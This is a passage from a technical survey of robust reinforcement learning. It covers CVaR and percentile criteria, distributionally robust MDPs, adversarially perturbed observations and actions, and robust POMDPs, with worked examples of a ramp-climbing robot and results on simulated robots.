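**Average over models.** Domain randomisation is the common way to train a policy for average performance across models. Engineers vary the simulator's parameters at random, usually within ranges fixed in advance, and train the agent across these variations. As Hwang and Hong explain, the hope is that an agent that has seen enough variety will work in the real world without further training.

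The result depends on how often each variant appears. In the example, if the other two cases were equally common, the robot would go slow only if the success probability were 0.6 on more than about 69 per cent of the simulated ramps. Averaging also gives the robot a reason to find out which tyres it has, which the worst-case criterion often does not. If it knew its tyres before each climb, it would go slow on the worn ones and fast on the others, and earn 8.5 on average instead of 8.2.

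**Percentile.** Delage and Mannor, whose method Moos and colleagues describe, treat the transition probabilities and rewards as random draws and look for the policy with the highest y such that

Probability( expected return ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 1/3, going fast scores 9, because two of the three cases reach 9. With δ = 0.3, the score drops to 6 and the robot goes slow. With δ = 0, the criterion equals the worst case. A percentile does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are, so the score for δ = 1/3 would still be 9 if a fast climb on worn tyres always failed.

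**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the mean reward over a chosen fraction of the cases, counted from the worst. For the worst two thirds, it is the average of 9 and 6, or 7.5. If a fast climb on worn tyres always failed, this would fall to 4.5, so CVaR depends on how bad the worst cases are. The robot's choice changes when the fraction is exactly one half. The worst half consists of the whole 0.6 case and half of the 0.9 case, with an average reward of 7.

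The learning method EPOpt applies CVaR to a collection of simulators. It alternates between training the agent for the bad cases in the current collection and using data from the target system to adjust how likely each simulator is. According to Moos and colleagues, EPOpt controlled a simulated hopping robot over a wide range of body masses without losing performance. The designers had made sure that the collection included the target for this test, but in further experiments a badly chosen collection needed only a few rounds of adjustment.

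### Distributions over models

The average, the percentile and CVaR require a probability for each model, and engineers may not trust the ones they have. A distributionally robust MDP applies the worst-case idea to those probabilities. Its uncertainty set contains distributions μ over models, and Xu and colleagues write the problem as

max over π of min over μ in 𝓕 of E over (P, r) drawn from μ of [ expected return of π in (P, r) ].

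On the dry ramp, let 𝓕 contain every μ whose three probabilities have absolute differences from 1/3 that sum to at most 0.4. The adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the best case to the worst, which lowers the score for going fast from 8.17 to 7.47. The robot still goes fast, whereas applying the same limit directly to a success probability of 0.9 leads to a tie.

This formulation is less conservative than the plain worst case only if 𝓕 prevents the adversary from putting all the probability on the worst model. With a budget of 4/3, the adversary can assign probability 1 to the 0.6 case, and the score is 6 again. The engineers still have to choose the size of a set, as in an ordinary robust MDP. Common choices for 𝓕 include all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, and all distributions whose mean and spread fall within set limits.

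For a single climb, μ matters only through the average success probability it implies. The set 𝓕 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary uncertainty set in which this probability lies between 0.747 and 0.887. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) mentions a general result of this kind by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, who reduced distributionally robust problems to standard robust MDPs.

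Averaging the models in this way is safe if each step has its own independent draw, but it can fail if one draw applies to the whole task. Suppose the robot has to climb the ramp twice on the same tyres, and the three cases are equally likely. The probability of two successes is the average of 0.95², 0.9² and 0.6², or 0.691. Squaring the average success probability gives 0.667, which is too low because tyres that are good on the first climb are also good on the second.

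The term "distributionally robust" is confusing because it has two uses. Ghosh and colleagues use it for a problem whose uncertainty set contains transition laws, as in Iyengar's definition, whereas the uncertainty set of a distributionally robust MDP contains distributions over such laws. Both uses fit the general idea in optimisation that an adversary picks the distribution of some random quantity. That quantity is the next state in Iyengar's definition and the model in a distributionally robust MDP.

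### The charge of conservatism

Moos and colleagues object that the worst-case criterion can produce a policy that performs at a mediocre level under all possible parameters, just to do better under the worst ones. They add that an ordinary policy may do better if the simulator is close to reality. On the dry ramp, the worst-case robot gains 1 on worn tyres by going slow but loses 2.5 and 2 in the other two cases, an average loss of about 1.2 per climb.

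A related complaint is that one implausible model can change the robot's choice. Suppose the set contains only the success probabilities 0.95 and 0.9, so the robot goes fast. Adding a model with a success probability of 0.1 makes the robot go slow, however implausible that model is. Under the average criterion, a model with a one per cent chance of being right would lower the score by less than 0.1.

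Hwang and Hong blame this problem for the poor performance of some earlier learning methods. With an R-contamination set, the adversary can move the agent to any state in a single step. In their example, a gust may push a drone to a nearby position but not to the other end of the map. To fix this, they restrict q to neighbouring states, meaning those that some action can reach in one step under the nominal model.

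The difference can be large. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1 for the robot on the daily ramp, and that somewhere on the site there is a ravine from which a robot never returns. With the original set, the adversary can send the robot into the ravine after one climb in ten, even though the ramp doesn't lead there. Always going slow then has a value of 7/(1 − 0.81), or about 37. With the restricted set, the worst the adversary can do is send the robot to the repair shop for a day, and the value is about 64.

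Hwang and Hong prove that their algorithm for small state spaces converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning. In their experiments, the algorithm and its neural-network versions collected more reward than standard methods and earlier robust ones when the test environment differed from the training environment. But the list of neighbours comes from the nominal model, so the restriction also excludes any real hazard that the training environment lacks.

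Other researchers keep the uncertainty set and change the objective. Xu and Mannor proposed a weighted sum,

λ · (nominal value) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case value).

With a nominal success probability of 0.9, going fast on the dry ramp scores 9λ + 6(1 − λ), so the robot goes fast if λ is above one third. When the rewards are uncertain, one can compute all the policies that offer the best nominal value for a given worst-case value. When the transitions are uncertain, the solution may depend on the past as well as the current state, which can make it intractable.

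Moos and colleagues also report approaches that limit how often the adversary may interfere. In "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", Mannor and colleagues let the parameters deviate from their nominal values in only a few states. They later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. In their experiments, the resulting policies did better than both worst-case and ordinary policies. Derman and colleagues instead rebuild the uncertainty set in each episode from the data so far. Their agents adapted to changed dynamics much faster than robust agents with a fixed set.

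Most of these replies accept the complaint about the particular set or objective but keep some form of the worst case. The plain worst-case criterion also has advantages. It requires no probabilities over models, and its guarantee holds for the true system if that system is in the set. An average of 8.2 over three kinds of tyres does not help the owner of a robot with worn ones, who can expect only 6. The worst-case criterion is therefore easier to defend when a single failure would be very serious, or when nobody can say how likely the models are. It is hard to defend when the set is a rough guess and the robot will make thousands of climbs under varied conditions.

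### How risk and robustness are linked

The CVaR scores in the table average over the worst models. Risk researchers usually apply CVaR to outcomes instead, which also counts bad luck under a known model. The two methods can lead to different choices. With the three equally likely cases, a fast climb fails 18.3 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 7.2 over the worst 55 per cent of models, which favours going fast, but 6.7 over the worst 55 per cent of individual climbs, which favours going slow.

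Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that implicit quantile networks, which learn the whole distribution of returns, capture randomness in the outcomes but not the agent's lack of knowledge. Ensemble quantile networks capture both by training several networks and using how much their predictions differ as a measure of what the agent doesn't know.

Yet CVaR over outcomes is itself a worst case over models. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Take a single known transition law P, and let α be the share of outcomes to be averaged. Now let an adversary replace P with another law P̂, which may depend on the past, as long as no complete sequence of events h becomes more than 1/α times as likely:

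P̂(h) / P(h) ≤ 1/α for every h.

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the return under P. The adversary in effect redistributes probability among the possible sequences. It does the most harm by multiplying the probabilities of sequences by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. These sequences had a total probability of α under P, so the new expected return is the mean over the worst share α of the original distribution.

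The dry ramp has a success probability of 0.9. With α = 1/2, the worst half of all climbs contains every failure, so one in five of these climbs fails and their mean reward is 8. An adversary that can at most double any probability can raise the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.2, which also gives an expected reward of 8. A smaller α lets the adversary increase probabilities by a larger factor, and when α is below one third, the robot goes slow.

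The limit applies to the adversary's changes over the whole sequence of steps. If the robot gets two attempts and earns 10 unless both fail, both fail with probability 0.01. An adversary that could double the chance of failure separately at each attempt would raise this probability to 0.04. With a shared limit of 2, the adversary can raise it only to 0.02. The set is therefore not rectangular over time, even though it comes from a standard measure of risk.

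Despite this equivalence, CVaR doesn't protect against events that P wrongly excludes. The adversary can only multiply probabilities, and multiplying zero still gives zero. If the engineers wrongly believe that a fast climb never fails, its CVaR is 10 for every α, and even a very cautious agent will climb fast.

As α approaches zero, only the worst possible outcome counts. Matthias Heger used this criterion in an early worst-case method, which Moos and colleagues describe as very conservative. Any fast climb that could fail is then worth 0, whether it fails one time in ten or one in a million. Robust MDPs avoid this extreme because they take the worst case only over models.

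### Whether an average-case method is robust

Researchers differ on whether robustness refers only to worst-case performance. Xu and colleagues describe robust reinforcement learning as improving worst-case performance "deterministically or statistically". Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, use a broader definition that counts a policy as robust if it is suited to either the worst-case or the expected transition law in the set. They maximise the average because they consider worst-case analysis, which treats the environment as an opponent, too pessimistic.

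Their method learns a representation that can be recombined for new rewards and new dynamics. In a grid world with unseen combinations of the two, it reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a baseline designed for changing rewards. This is evidence that the method applies widely, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few environments where the policy fails badly.

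An average-case method can count as robust under Moos and colleagues' definition, since an agent trained on many masses may well cope with a new one. Chen and Li's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires the policy to become less sensitive to changes in the model. On the dry ramp, averaging over the three cases gives the same policy as the nominal model, which has a success probability of 0.9. The robot goes fast under this policy, and its expected reward still varies between 6 and 9.5, whereas it would not vary if the robot went slow.

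Averaging sometimes leads to caution. If worn tyres lowered the success probability to 0.1, the average for going fast would be 6.5 and the robot would go slow, but only because going fast would have the lower expected reward. For a single climb, maximising the average over the models is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on one model with the average success probability. The objective therefore does not distinguish uncertainty about the tyres from uncertainty about how the climb will turn out. Iyengar introduced the word "ambiguity" to preserve that distinction.

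It therefore seems best to apply the word "robust" to the policy when the training objective is an average. Domain randomisation can produce a robust policy, and tests on individual unseen systems can show whether it has. Optimising the average doesn't guarantee a robust policy, and anyone who claims robustness on that basis should at least state which models the average includes and how much weight each one has.

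## Uncertain observations

The definitions so far mostly assume that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot that relies on sensors may be mistaken about this. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a separate definition of robustness to such errors. The environment changes according to the true state, but the policy receives a state that an adversary may have altered. For example, noise in a car's GPS reading doesn't move the car (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, 2021).

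### The state-adversarial MDP

A state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, is an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. This set contains the states that the adversary may report when the true state is s. Each step goes as follows:

1. The system is in state s.
2. The adversary ν reports a state ŝ = ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy picks action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state depend on s and a, and no longer on ŝ.

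In robot simulations, a state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. B(s) usually contains every list in which each number is within ε of its true value, a set called an L∞ ball. This gives all the sensors the same margin of error. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead constructs non-uniform sets, and uses them only to evaluate policies, not to train them.

For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value satisfies

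Ṽ(s) = Σ over a of π(a | ν(s)) · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

The policy depends on ν(s), while the transition probabilities and the reward still depend on s. If the adversary always picks the most harmful report, the equation becomes

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

Repeated substitution converges to the solution, as it does for the ordinary Bellman equation. For the adversary, the fixed policy and the environment together form an ordinary MDP whose actions are the possible reports and whose rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed. Any method that solves an MDP can therefore find the worst case for a given policy.

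The adversary here tries only to lower the agent's reward. Xu and colleagues also describe attackers who try to lure the agent into a particular state. The worst-case value is still a lower bound against these attackers, provided their false reports stay within B(s).

### A moisture sensor that may be wrong

Suppose the ramp robot's moisture sensor can report "dry" or "wet" whatever the weather. The table gives the expected reward for three policies.

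| Policy | Dry, reported dry | Dry, reported wet | Wet, reported wet | Wet, reported dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the sensor | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Always slow | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always fast | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Following the sensor is best if the sensor is right, but earns only 5 on a wet ramp reported as dry. Always going slow earns 7 in every case, which is 2 less than following the sensor earns on a dry ramp when the sensor is right.

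Robustness to false observations doesn't always make the robot cautious. If four days in five are dry and every report may be false, always going fast earns an average of 8.2, while always going slow earns 7 and obeying the sensor guarantees an average of only 6.6. The two definitions can lead to opposite behaviour on the same ramp, because a robot that can trust its sensor but has to allow for an error of 0.3 in the success probabilities should always go slow.

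If the possible error is small, the robot can still use its sensor. Suppose the sensor measures moisture on a scale from 0 to 1, the ramp counts as wet above 0.5, and readings are off by at most 0.1. A robot that goes slow whenever the reading is above 0.4 will never go fast on a wet ramp, but it will also go slow on some ramps that are almost wet.

### Why a set of transition probabilities cannot describe this

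For a fixed policy, a false observation acts like a changed action. A robot that obeys its sensor and reads "dry" on a wet ramp goes fast, just as it would if the motor had ignored a command to go slow. (Adversaries that change the action directly are the subject of the next section.) In state s, the adversary can therefore produce any of the next-state distributions

{ Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · P(· | s, a), for ŝ in B(s) }.

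This set resembles the uncertainty set of a robust MDP, except that it depends on the policy π, whereas engineers specify a robust MDP's uncertainty set before anyone chooses a policy. For a wet ramp, the set contains one distribution if the robot always goes slow and two if it follows its sensor. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) defines the set of actions that an adversary can induce through false observations, which also depends on the policy.

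No fixed set of transition probabilities and rewards can reproduce the effect of the faulty sensor. In a robust MDP, the robot that obeys its sensor and the one that always goes fast would both observe that a dry ramp is dry and go fast, so they would have the same worst-case value there under any uncertainty set. With the faulty sensor, their worst-case values on a dry ramp are 7 and 9, respectively.

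Engineers could still construct a set that gives the right value for one finished policy, but the set would be wrong once further training changed that policy.

Protection against one kind of error also doesn't carry over to the other. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), this is because the agent in a robust MDP chooses its action from the true state, before the perturbation occurs. Choosing the same action in similar states therefore doesn't help. A faulty sensor doesn't reduce the reward of the robot that always goes fast, but worn tyres can reduce it from 9 to 6 on a dry ramp. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two definitions, since both are called "robust reinforcement learning".

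### When no policy is best from every state

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but the ramp with the faulty sensor does not. Always going fast is the only policy that guarantees 9 on a dry ramp, and always going slow is the only one that guarantees 7 on a wet ramp.

The 2020 paper proves that an SA-MDP need not have a stationary policy that is best from every state. Its counterexample has three states in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1, for staying in state 2 and for staying in state 3, and otherwise earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. (The printed transitions for states 2 and 3 don't fit the paper's own rewards and values. The version given here does.)

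If the agent sees the true state, it should move on from state 1 and stay in the other two. This policy has a value of 100 from every state. The values are quite different under the worst false reports.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on if the report is 1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
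| Toss a coin every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy fails completely because the adversary can always trigger the action that earns nothing. The same is true of any other policy that stays after some reports and moves on after others. The coin toss avoids this because it ignores the reports.

The example shows that a policy may have to randomise, since no deterministic policy matches the coin toss from all three states. It also has no stationary policy that is best from every state. To guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay after every report, but this earns 0 from state 1, where a coin toss earns 50.

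Knowing the starting state resolves the conflict, because the agent then needs a good guarantee from only one state. If it starts in state 1, the best stationary policy is to stay with a probability of about 0.9 whatever the report, which guarantees about 61. An agent that can count its steps can earn 100 without using the reports, by moving on once and then staying forever.

### Noise with a known law

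Many sensors are inaccurate even without an adversary. The usual model for this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each state produces observations with known probabilities. The agent can then use everything it has observed to calculate its belief, the probability that it is in each state.

Suppose half of all days are dry and the moisture sensor is wrong one time in ten, in either weather. After a report of "dry", the ramp is dry with probability 0.9, so going fast is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. A robot that follows the sensor earns 7.8 on average, compared with 7 for always going slow, so following the sensor is the best policy in the POMDP. If the sensor may be wrong every time, following it guarantees an average of 6, which is less than 7, so the robot should ignore it.

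The two models are still closely related. If the adversary in an SA-MDP commits to a fixed rule for its reports, that rule is a noise law, and the agent faces a POMDP. Solving this POMDP typically requires memory and is much harder than the adversary's problem against a fixed policy, which is an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the method of Pinto and colleagues, where the adversary pushes the robot, so fixing the adversary leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP.

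A small grid of cells containing a target and some traps illustrates the role of memory. An adversary may report any cell next to the agent's true one. An agent with an exactly optimal policy for the unperturbed grid reaches the target easily without the adversary, but the best adversary makes it run into a trap repeatedly. A POMDP solver found a policy that uses the history and is robust against the same adversary.

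*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory could earn more than any agent without it, by detecting and exploiting patterns in the reports. It also presents what it calls the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria between players with memory. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

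### Noise with an unknown law

An ambiguous noise distribution is an intermediate case between a known distribution and an adversary who can report anything in B(s). If the sensor's error rate is e and half of all days are dry, following the sensor's readings earns 8 − 2e on average.

| What the engineers know about e | Guarantee for obeying | Guarantee for always slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
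| Exactly 0.1 | 7.8 | 7 | Obey |
| Between 0 and 0.3 | 7.4 | 7 | Obey |
| Between 0 and 0.6 | 6.8 | 7 | Slow |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 6 | 7 | Slow |

The first row is an ordinary POMDP. The others are robust POMDPs, in which the agent guards against the worst law in a set. In the last row, the guarantee equals that of the SA-MDP.

*Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Osogami, 2015) defines a robust decision problem for a POMDP whose parameters are known only to lie in a given region. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) combines imperfect observation, ambiguous transition distributions and the worst-case criterion. Its main example is medicine, where tests give false positives and false negatives, so the doctor doesn't know the patient's exact state. If doctors have seldom tried a treatment, they also have too little data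 to estimate its effects reliably.

Combining robustness with partial observability creates a difficulty that neither robust MDPs nor POMDPs have. In a POMDP, the current belief contains everything the agent needs for its next decision. When several laws are possible, each may lead to a different belief, and Rasouli and Saghafian show that even the whole set of these beliefs does not give the agent all the information it needs.

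Suppose two laws, A and B, remain possible. The expected reward up to now is 9 under A and 2 under B. The agent can choose between two treatments:

| | Future reward under A | Future reward under B | Worst future reward | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Treatment Y | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

X is better because the criterion concerns the total reward, and one law has to account for both the past and the future. An agent that looked only at the future would choose Y. The agent therefore has to record a past reward for each possible belief, which Rasouli and Saghafian call the "reward-to-reach".

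The best policy may also have to randomise. A deterministic policy is enough if nature observes the agent's actions perfectly, for the same reason as in a robust MDP with (s,a)-rectangular sets.

In an earlier model by Saghafian, the agent takes a weighted average of the worst-case and best-case values. With e between 0 and 0.6, obeying the sensor is worth 6.8 at worst and 8 at best. Equal weights give 7.4, so the robot should obey.

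The idea of combining the two problems is much older than these models. Satia, whose 1973 article with Lave dealt with unknown transition probabilities, wrote a 1968 Stanford doctoral thesis titled *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices or/and Probabilistic Observation of States*.

### An early defence: smoothing the policy

If a policy acts in the same way for every state in B(s), a false report has no effect. The 2020 paper turns this into a bound on how much value a policy can lose to the adversary:

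V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ c · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ).

V is the policy's value without perturbation, and Ṽ is its value under the worst reports. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant c depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, c is about 20,000 times the largest reward, although no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. It mainly serves to motivate the defence, which during training penalises the largest change in behaviour that a report in B(s) can cause. The 2020 paper applied this penalty to PPO, DDPG and DQN, three standard learning methods.

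Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, later tested PPO with and without the penalty against eight attacks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with ε = 0.15, the penalty raised PPO's score under the most harmful attack from −128 to 2,839 and lowered its score without perturbation from 5,917 to 5,613.

On the walking robot Walker2d, with ε = 0.05, PPO with the penalty scored 4,323 without perturbation and at least 4,097 under the four attacks that use random noise or hand-designed rules. Under the most harmful of the four learned attacks, it scored 281, below ordinary PPO's lowest score of 540. Such tests can't prove a policy's worst-case value, because an untried attack could lower the score further.

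### Training against a learned adversary

The adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so its attack can be learned. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to solve this MDP using only the victim's behaviour. Earlier attacks had made two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, stop moving, which left them with a small positive reward. The learned adversary made them run in the opposite direction, which gave them a large negative reward.

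The 2021 paper distinguishes two weaknesses that such attacks exploit. One is in the neural network, whose output may change sharply after a tiny change in its input, and smoothing addresses this. The other is in the policy itself, as with the agent on the grid, whose policy was exact and involved no neural network. Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with a valley that has a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. The agent should take the narrow bridge in clear weather and the wide one in fog. A penalty on abrupt changes of behaviour doesn't teach the agent to make this choice, because it has to plan for its own future mistakes.

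Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and the adversary in turn, each against the current version of the other. They also found that a network with memory can be more robust. The drawback is the amount of training, which Nakanishi and colleagues put at about twice that of comparable methods.

Their own method, VALT, avoids the second learning process. For a fixed policy, the adversary's gain from a false report is the agent's expected loss from the actions that the report causes. The agent's own value estimates therefore already show which reports would hurt it most. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the adversary picks a report ŝ with a probability proportional to

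p(ŝ | s) · exp( −V(s, ŝ) / α ),

where p is uniform over B(s), and V(s, ŝ) is the value of being in s and acting on the report ŝ. This is the same formula that gives the worst distribution in Iyengar's relative-entropy sets, with α in the role of β. A smaller α makes harmful reports more likely. The version called VALT-EPS puts extra probability on the single worst report and spreads the rest evenly.

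Both versions build on SAC, a standard method that needs fewer training steps than PPO because it reuses old data. In each table cell, the first number is the average reward without perturbation and the second is the lowest average reward under any of eight attacks.

| Task | ε | SAC | SAC with smoothing | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
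| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The gain is clearest on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS has more than twice the worst-case score of smoothing alone. But without perturbation it earns 45 per cent less reward than SAC, so whether it is worth using depends on how likely such false observations are. On Hopper, ordinary SAC already withstands the attacks, so there is little to gain. On Walker2d, smoothing alone has the best worst-case score.

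On Ant, PPO with smoothing has a worst-case score of 3,196, higher than either version of VALT, though it needed 10 million training steps instead of 3 million. This comparison is not exact because one of the eight attacks differs between PPO and SAC. The scores also vary a lot. Each comes from 20 runs of a single policy, chosen as the median of several trained policies, and the standard deviation for VALT-EPS on Walker2d under its worst attack is 2,428.

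Nakanishi and colleagues also built a version of SAC that trains against a separate learned adversary, which is closer to the definition of an SA-MDP. Its worst-case score was lower than that of smoothing alone on three of the four tasks. They suspect that the two learners have trouble reaching a balance point, and that VALT's softer adversary makes this easier. Too much disturbance can also disrupt training, as Pinto and colleagues found with physical forces. When VALT-SOFT collected all its experience on Ant under false observations, the agent became too pessimistic and training broke down. An even mix of true and false observations generally worked well.

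## Uncertain actions and rewards

Even when an agent observes the state correctly and chooses a good action, a different action may be carried out. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives examples from robotics, such as a failing actuator, and from medicine, where a patient may refuse a drug, forget it or take too much.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two definitions of robustness to errors in the agent's actions. In one, an adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action, and in the other it always shifts the action a little. A number α between 0 and 1 measures the adversary's power in both.

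### An adversary that replaces the action

At each step, the system carries out the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α. If the agent follows π and the adversary follows π̄, the system behaves as if it followed the mixed policy

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

The value of π is its expected discounted reward against the most harmful π̄. Tessler and colleagues call this model a probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP) and compare the adversary's interventions to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

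On the dry ramp, going fast earns 9 on average and going slow earns 7, so the adversary always goes slow. With α = 0.1, choosing fast is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and choosing slow is still worth 7. On the wet ramp the adversary goes fast, which lowers the value of choosing slow from 7 to 6.8.

For longer tasks, let Q(s, a) be the value of the system carrying out action a in state s, when both sides play optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation becomes

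V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

The agent's and adversary's choices appear in separate terms, so neither side gains by hiding its choice from the other. Tessler and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and that it doesn't matter which side commits first.

In a task with a single step, the adversary lowers the values of the actions without changing their order. In longer tasks, it can change the agent's choices, because the agent learns to avoid places where one wrong action loses a lot of reward. Suppose a robot can take a narrow ledge, where steering straight earns 10 and steering off earns nothing, or a wide road, where every action earns 8. Ignoring discounting, the ledge is worth 9 with α = 0.1 and 7 with α = 0.3. The robot should switch to the road when α exceeds 0.2.

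### Action replacement as a robust MDP

The adversary's interference can be moved from the action into the model. Suppose the agent chooses a and the adversary would choose b. Averaging over who gets control gives

- transition probabilities (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, b),
- an expected reward of (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b).

The adversary's choice of b is therefore equivalent to choosing these probabilities and this reward directly. If it picks b at random, the result is an average of such models. The models produced by all the adversary's options form an uncertainty set, so the PR-MDP becomes a robust MDP with uncertain transitions and rewards.

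The equivalence holds only if the transitions and the reward come from the same b. The formula from Tessler and colleagues minimises over a set of transitions and a set of rewards, which, read literally, allows a different b for each. Suppose one wrong action earns 0 now and 10 later, while another earns 10 now and 0 later. Either action gives the agent a total of 10, but an adversary that could combine the first action's reward with the second action's transitions would leave it with nothing.

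The resulting set is much smaller than an R-contamination set with R = α, in which the adversary can move the agent to any state. Here the adversary can only take actions that are available to the agent. This should also make learning easier, since a robot can discover the effects of every intervention by trying its own actions, whereas no action led into the ditch with the two winches. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* presents an algorithm whose worst-case regret has the best possible order of growth for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

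The same restriction excludes worn tyres from the set, because none of the robot's actions reduces the grip of its tyres. Under this definition, the robot should go fast on the dry ramp for every α below 1, whereas a robot that guards against an error of 0.3 in the success probability should go slow.

### An adversary that shifts the action

The second definition requires actions that can be averaged, such as torques or speeds. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the system carries out

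(1 − α) a + α ā.

Tessler and colleagues call this a noisy action robust MDP, or NR-MDP, and compare the adversary to a constant interfering force or an unexpectedly heavy body. If torques range from −1 to 1, the adversary can choose ā = −a, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2α of the intended torque. With α = 0.1, the motor loses a fifth of its torque. Morimoto and Doya's heavy pendulum, which in effect lost two thirds of its torque, corresponds to α = 1/3.

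The two definitions can lead to different recommended actions even in a single step. Suppose a robot receives a reward of ten times its speed up to 0.8, and no reward above 0.8 because its wheels spin. Its speed can range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.1.

- **Replacement:** the robot should command 0.8, as it would without an adversary. The adversary makes the wheels spin one time in ten, so the value is 7.2.
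- **Shift:** a command of 0.8 can become 0.82, which earns nothing. The best fixed command is about 0.78, which the adversary can turn into any speed from 0.7 to 0.8, so the guarantee is 7.

Under the second definition, the robot has to keep a safety margin.

The agent may also have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state example in which the action is a number from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the action that the system carries out. With α = 0.1, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, so the system carries out 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary can't predict which it will be. The adversary's best choice is then 0, and the expected reward is 0.81.

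This makes planning harder. For action replacement, Tessler and colleagues alternate between computing the agent's best response to a fixed adversary and improving the adversary by one step, which is an ordinary minimisation. For shifted actions, planning requires solving a small game in every state.

They also give a gentler method for action replacement, in which the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for a full update (η = 1) and 0.99 for η = 0.1. The gentler method is therefore slower, but they expect it to be less sensitive to errors, and they based their neural-network experiments on it.

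### Tests on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues added both kinds of adversary to DDPG and tested the resulting algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first tuned the methods on the hopping robot, trying α = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, several ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three exploration schemes. They trained each configuration from five random starting points and ran the final policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary but with body masses that had not occurred in training.

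With action replacement, performance was best for α between 0.1 and 0.15 and declined outside that range. With shifted actions, there was no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change the results radically. The chosen value was α = 0.1 for both, with ten agent updates per adversary update for replacement and one for shifts.

Tessler and colleagues then used the settings they had tuned on the hopping robot on other simulated robots, without further tuning. In most tasks, both methods did better than ordinary DDPG, with or without random noise replacing some of the actions. The inverted pendulum was an exception, where action replacement did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the settings may not suit this task, or that an adversary this powerful prevents the agent from learning to balance the pole at all.

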